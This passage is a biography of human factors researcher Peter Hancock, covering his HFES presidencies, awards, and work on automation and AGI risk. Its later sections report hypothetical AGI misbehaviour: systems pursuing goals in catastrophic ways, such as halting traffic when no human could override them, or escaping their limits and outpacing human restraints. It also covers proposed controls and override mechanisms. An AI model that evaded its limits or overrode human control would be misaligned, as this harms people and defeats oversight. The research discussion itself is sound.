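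*Hoax Springs Eternal* (2014) is about "cognitive deception", which acts on people's beliefs and reasoning, unlike a conjuror's sleight of hand, which fools the senses. Hancock examined six disputed objects: the Cross of King Arthur, Drake's Plate of Brass, the Kensington Runestone, the Vinland Map, Piltdown Man and the Shroud of Turin. He wanted to explain why such objects still persuade people despite evidence against their supposed origins, and how people can guard against hoaxes.

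Drake's plate shows how expectation helps a hoax succeed. It was found in California in 1936 and appeared to be the plate that Francis Drake left there in 1579. Herbert Bolton, a historian at Berkeley who had long told his students to look out for it, declared it genuine. Tests in the 1970s showed that the brass was modern. Bolton was an expert, but he also very much wanted the plate to exist. Hancock argued that people sometimes take part in their own deception in this way.

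*Transports of Delight* (2017) returns to technology. Its subtitle, *How Technology Materializes Human Imagination*, suggests that Hancock treated machines as giving physical form to what people imagine. On this view, desire helps explain technology, as does practical need.

Hancock also wrote a popular history, *Richard III and the Murder in the Tower* (2009). An author note at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln links the book to his interest in time, the subject of his doctorate.

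### The second HFES presidency, 2020–2021

Hancock became president of HFES again in October 2020. HFES lists only one other two-time president, Julien Christensen. In *My Year as President of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (2020-2021)* (2021), Hancock wrote that during his first term, in 2000, the president mainly had to offer direction and inspiration, chair two council meetings and give an address. Twenty years later, the job was close to full-time.

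As president-elect of HFES, Hancock was supposed to lead a planning day in March 2020, before a health care symposium in Toronto. He was already in the city when the pandemic emergency began, and he briefly thought the society's future was in doubt. He took office while HFES was holding its first virtual annual meeting.

The most pressing problem was HFES's membership, which had traditionally been about 4,500 but had fallen to around 1,200 at the start of 2021. Hancock wrote personally to colleagues who had let their membership lapse, while the membership committee ran its own campaign. By the time he left in October, HFES had nearly 3,000 members.

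Some of this recovery may have been late renewals, since the low figure comes from the start of the year. Hancock said the problem was smaller but not solved. He did not blame the pandemic alone, and thought a professional society now had to work out what it offered its members.

The society's finances also improved, from a net loss to a positive income. Hancock attributed this largely to the 2021 health care symposium, which had 745 registrants, and credited its organizers. During his year the society also published policy statements on energy and the environment and on reducing deadly force in policing. He called nearly all of these achievements collective and singled out his predecessor, Susan Hallbeck, for getting the society through the crisis.

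### Awards and fellowships

Hancock received several honors for work he had begun before moving to Florida. In 2003 the International Ergonomics Association gave him its Liberty Mutual Medal for safety research, which included the Minnesota experiments that put two drivers on the same virtual road. In 2015 ASHRAE, the American society for heating and air-conditioning engineers, made him an honorary member, which was unusual for a psychologist. The honor reflected the influence of his heat research on standards for working conditions. By his own count, he was the thirteenth honorary member since the society was founded in the 1890s.

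The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers made Hancock a fellow from January 2017 for contributions to adaptive human-systems engineering, according to UCF's *Psychology Professor Selected as IEEE Fellow* (2016). His early studies of how to share tasks between pilot and machine belong to this field.

HFES, his own society, has honored him for different kinds of work. It gave him the Jack A. Kraft Innovator Award in 2005 for extending human factors to new areas, and the Paul M. Fitts Education Award in 2008 for educating and training specialists. In 2013 he received its Alexander C. Williams, Jr., Design Award, which is for contributions to the design of a major operational system. The society had not given that award in the previous four years.

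## From automation to autonomous agents and AGI, 2014–2026

Hancock distrusted the direction of technology well before he wrote about artificial intelligence. In his profile for HFES, which lists no award later than 2010, he blamed the "often mindless power of technology" for condemning most people to frustration and servitude, when it ought to do the opposite. At that stage he mainly complained that technology had enormous influence but designers did a poor job of making it achieve its declared goals. From 2014 he also asked whether machines should take over some tasks at all, and later what would happen if machines developed their own goals.

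### Whether to automate at all

In *Automation: How Much Is Too Much?* (2014), Hancock asked whether designers should automate a task, whereas they usually ask whether they can. He argued that automating every technical function would eventually spoil the quality of human life, and he discussed tasks and pastimes that people might want to exempt.

In his cockpit experiments, Hancock had judged automation by performance and workload. By that standard, people should usually hand over tasks that a machine does better. In 2014 he added a different standard, because people can value doing a task even if a machine would do it better.

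It is hard to decide which tasks to protect. Driving is a pleasure for some people and a chore for others, and an automated car would give someone with poor eyesight more freedom. Letting everyone choose would respect these differences, but the choice may not last if insurers or employers penalize people who do such tasks themselves.

Funding from Mazda gave Hancock a chance to study what drivers would lose to automation. His CV lists about $300,000 in 2017 from MNAO, Mazda's North American business, for research on "flow" in driving, the state of being absorbed in an activity. It lists about $500,000 more in 2018 for work on performance and driving.

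*Imposing Limits on Autonomous Systems* (2017) distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows a largely fixed series of steps to reach one of a few outcomes its designers intended. An autonomous system learns from what it encounters and permanently changes what it can do, so its actions become harder to predict. For example, a simple cruise control holds 65 miles per hour the same way on every trip, but a delivery robot that chooses its own routes and learns from each trip may behave quite differently on its thousandth trip than on its first.

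This affects how people can keep a machine safe. In 1986 Hancock co-wrote a paper on "exclusion guarding", which keeps factory workers out of a robot's reach. A fence may be enough for a robot that is bolted to the floor and repeats one movement, but if a system keeps learning, limits that suit it when it leaves the factory may not suit it a year later. That is a good reason to set limits early and keep checking them, although early on people know least about what the machine will do.

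### The 2019 debate on self-driving cars

In an article on the World Economic Forum's website, *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?*, Hancock questioned the claim that removing the driver would prevent most crashes. Supporters of self-driving cars often base this claim on the fact that driver error plays a part in more than 90% of American crashes. That figure counts only crashes. A comparison of people with machines would also need to include how often each avoids a crash, and nobody records the crashes that do not happen. If people crash only once in a billion chances to do so, a machine that never gets tired or drunk could still be worse.

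He made a broader case in *Some Pitfalls in the Promises of Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which the journal *Ergonomics* published with replies from other researchers. One difficulty, which follows from his work on vigilance, is that a driver who rarely has to intervene will probably be slow to do so when it matters.

Joost de Winter asked in the title of his reply whether the pitfalls of automation were "a faulty narrative". Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, replied with *The Limits of Highly Autonomous Vehicles*. In 2017 Endsley had described a problem similar to Hancock's, that human supervisors become less prepared to take over as an automated system becomes more reliable. Colleen Emmenegger and Donald Norman contributed *The Challenges of Automation in the Automobile*. Norman had already warned about partial automation, in which the car drives itself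 most of the time but still needs a person to step in.

Hancock's case depends heavily on whether the automation is partial or full, because inattentive supervisors are a serious problem for a car that needs supervision but not for one that can pull over safely by itself. His point about fair comparisons applies to both kinds of automation and is easier to answer, because companies can collect crash rates per mile and compare them with those of human drivers on the same roads.

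Hancock answered the replies in *Some Promises in the Pitfalls of Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), whose title reverses that of his original paper. That year he also published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on the future of transportation, with the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh and the journalist Jack Stewart. It won an Aerospace Medical Association award for best paper.

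### Three groups of controls for AGI

In January 2019 Hancock wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI) for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. AGI is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. His co-authors were Paul Salmon, a human factors researcher at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, and Tony Carden. The three said that fully functioning AGI did not yet exist, and cited estimates that it would arrive between 2029 and the end of the century.

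They worried less about malice than about a capable system finding an efficient but terrible way to do its job. A system assigned to prevent HIV might kill everyone who carries the virus. A military drone might destroy a whole community to be sure of hitting its target. Many controls on human behavior depend on conscience and emotion, and an AGI could do great harm without having either.

Salmon, Carden and Hancock called for work on three groups of controls:

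- Controls on designers and developers, to make sure that they build safe systems.
- Controls inside the AGI, such as "common sense", morals, operating procedures and rules for making decisions.
- Controls in the wider society, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure.

They proposed using human factors methods to find out which controls are missing. Suppose a city plans to let an AGI manage its traffic. Researchers would first model the existing controls, including the traffic laws and the officials who can overrule the system, and then model how the AGI might behave under them. It might, for instance, cut road deaths by stopping nearly all the traffic when no official could quickly overrule it. The researchers would then add a faster override and run the model again to see whether this removed the risk.

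The method requires predictions about a system that, according to the article, will devise its own strategies and may develop its own goals, so researchers could easily leave out the behavior that turns out to matter. They could still find some weaknesses without predicting much, such as nobody being able to switch the system off. The controls inside the AGI are harder to develop. Building morals into a machine is a large unsolved problem, and listing it as a control does little to solve it.

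The three also made their case to specialists in *Putting the Humanity into Inhuman Systems*, published online in 2020 and in print in 2021. Salmon then led a three-year project to design and test controls in each group. According to UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence*, the project would also produce guidelines for people who have to implement the controls.

The Australian Research Council approved a modest grant for the project in December 2019, for a term from December 2020 to December 2023. The first version of the council's grant record, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), lists A$460,522. A later version lists A$506,574.20, exactly 10% more, probably just because it adds Australia's sales tax.

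Hancock's formal role is unclear, because his CV lists the project twice with different roles. In one entry he is a partner investigator on a grant of US$484,093. In the other he is an international collaborator on a grant of $300,000, with $12,000 for his part, and he adds without explanation, "UCF Office of Research denied my participation". The Australian dollar was worth about 70 US cents when the council approved the grant, so $300,000 is roughly right in US dollars, and the $484,093 may be in Australian dollars but mislabelled as US.

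Hancock kept publishing with Salmon's group. In one paper, he, Scott McLean and others considered an AGI as the manager of a soccer team.

### *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions*

Hancock set out his own argument in *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions*, which the journal *Human-Computer Interaction* published online in 2021 and in print in 2022. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines are becoming autonomous. In 2021 Hancock doubted that anyone could point to a fully autonomous machine, but he thought technology was clearly heading that way.
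2. Independent machines will bring great benefits, but also serious threats, possibly including threats to human existence.
3. The future will probably be neither a utopia nor a nightmare, but the ground rules people are setting now will push it toward one or the other.
4. People should therefore prepare for harmful actions in advance and develop controls before such machines arrive.

Even a modest chance of catastrophe would justify a good deal of preparation, so the first premise need not be certain. But the conclusion does depend on preparation being useful, which is harder to show for machines that do not exist yet. Controls designed too early could fail to address the real danger and leave people falsely confident. Waiting is also risky, because people might not be able to correct their mistakes once an agent is sufficiently capable.

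The journal published several commentaries with the paper. In *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021), Kimon Kieslich agreed that the growth of AI is unstoppable, and discussed public opinion and how societies use the technology. This fills a gap in Hancock's argument. He proposed measures for humanity to take, but humanity does not act as one, and governments are unlikely to adopt costly controls that voters do not want. Public opinion can also affect where AI is used, such as in policing or schools, even if nobody can stop its development.

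Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who also wrote a commentary, has long argued that designers should build powerful tools that stay under human control, instead of autonomous agents. If he is right, Hancock's first premise describes a choice that designers could make differently. But agents that work without supervision save their owners time and money, so a designer who doesn't build them may lose business to one who does.

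Salmon's commentary called for urgent work on controls. Hancock answered the commentators in *Advisory Adumbrations about Autonomy's Acceptability* (2022).

### Advising the Air Force and Army

In March 2019 Hancock joined the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of about 50 people that studies questions for the service's leaders. According to the University of Central Florida's *U.S. Air Force Taps Psychology Professor For Scientific Advisory Board* (2019), he planned to contribute his knowledge of training and said that even the greatest machines are "still being operated by people".

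Hancock's first study for the board, under Endsley, was on training and education. His next was *Understanding and Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, for which he was a member of the study group.

Wojton and Porter, who were developing ways to provide assurance for autonomous systems, briefed the board for this study. They explained that testers cannot try a system in every situation, so they have to infer how it will behave in the others from the situations they have tried. For example, a drone that identifies vehicles correctly over a desert will probably also do so over snow if it recognizes their shape, but it may not if it has learned to look for dark patches on pale sand. Testers cannot make this inference when the system is a black box, as AI often is. Wojton and Porter concluded that testers need a model of how the system makes decisions.

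The problem is worse if the drone is autonomous by Hancock's 2017 definition, because a drone that keeps learning after the test may change its behavior even over the desert. Testers would then have to keep checking it in service.

The Secretary of Defense suspended the board and 41 other advisory boards in January 2021. Hancock rejoined in January 2023 and worked on a study of development and operational testing. In 2019 he had also joined the Army's equivalent board, where he took part in studies of simulation and recruiting.

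His service on the Air Force board ended on April 25, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the terms of everyone on the Defense Department's advisory committees. The Air Force announced 14 new board members on July 20, 2026, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which employs the new vice chair. Hancock is not among the names ExecutiveGov listed.

### Ten views of AGI in 2023

By 2023 Hancock had become much more pessimistic about what his field could do. That year he and nine other human factors researchers, including Salmon, McLean and Carden, published separate answers to three questions: what the main risks of AGI are, which ideas from human factors matter most, and how the field can help.

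Hancock described an "autonomy paradox". He thought that people's autonomy tends to shrink as that of machines grows, even though promoters present AGI as a way to give people more autonomy. He also expected AGI to behave in unforeseen ways within its limits while trying to change those limits. People would try to restrain it, but he thought the AGI would probably win, perhaps in attoseconds. An attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second, too short for any computer to do anything, so he presumably meant only that people would have no time to react.

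He was no more hopeful about human factors. He wrote that companies adopt human-centered design when it helps their profits and drop it when it seems to threaten them, and that professional standards take too long to write to keep up with AGI. In his first HFES presidency he had told colleagues that they belonged in the lead, and the 2019 article had said that their methods could produce controls well before AGI arrived. He now expected the field's influence to be "laudable, logical, but little-felt".

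His point about slow standards is persuasive, but his prediction that AGI would win is less persuasive because he attributed a growing "will to power" to it without explaining where this would come from. Possibly, because more resources and fewer restrictions help with almost any goal, a system might seek them as a means to other ends. But power-seeking would then be a risk for designers to test for and reduce, not a certainty.

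His co-authors disagreed about whether AGI was coming. Nancy Cooke thought it was impossible and a distraction from building narrow tools that complement people. Missy Cummings was more concerned about people who believed they already had it, such as Tesla drivers who climbed into the back seat. Catherine Burns saw the danger in what AGI would learn from people, including their hatred and racism. McLean had come to think that AGI might be possible, though a long way off, and Neville Stanton cited predictions ranging from 50–100 years to never.

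The longer forecasts already look doubtful. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the result does not show that AI can do everything people can, but it makes 2029, the earliest date in the 2019 article, much easier to believe than a wait of 50 years.

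### Recent work

Hancock's funded research in these years was still largely about people. Between 2019 and 2024 he received about $760,000 from the FAA to study how airlines should train pilots for unexpected events. This work becomes more important as automation improves, because routine flying is automated but the crew must still handle unexpected events.

His essays were more radical. In *Are Humans Still Necessary?* (2023), he questioned the assumption that people belong at the center of the systems they build, since automated and intelligent machines depend on them less and less. The question is awkward for human factors, the science of fitting machines to people. He returned to the rise of intelligent technologies in *Isles of Autonomy* (2025), and that year he and Gabriella Hancock published *Will Human Factors and Ergonomics Survive?* He and de Winter, his critic in the debate on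 cars, also wrote about ChatGPT's effects on academic work.

There is little evidence of what Hancock thinks of the most recent advances in AI. His online CV, as of September 2026, lists no papers dated 2026 and no keynote talks after April 2022. The papers he had submitted by 2025 include one with Robert Hoffman on why empathy between people and machines must be mutual.
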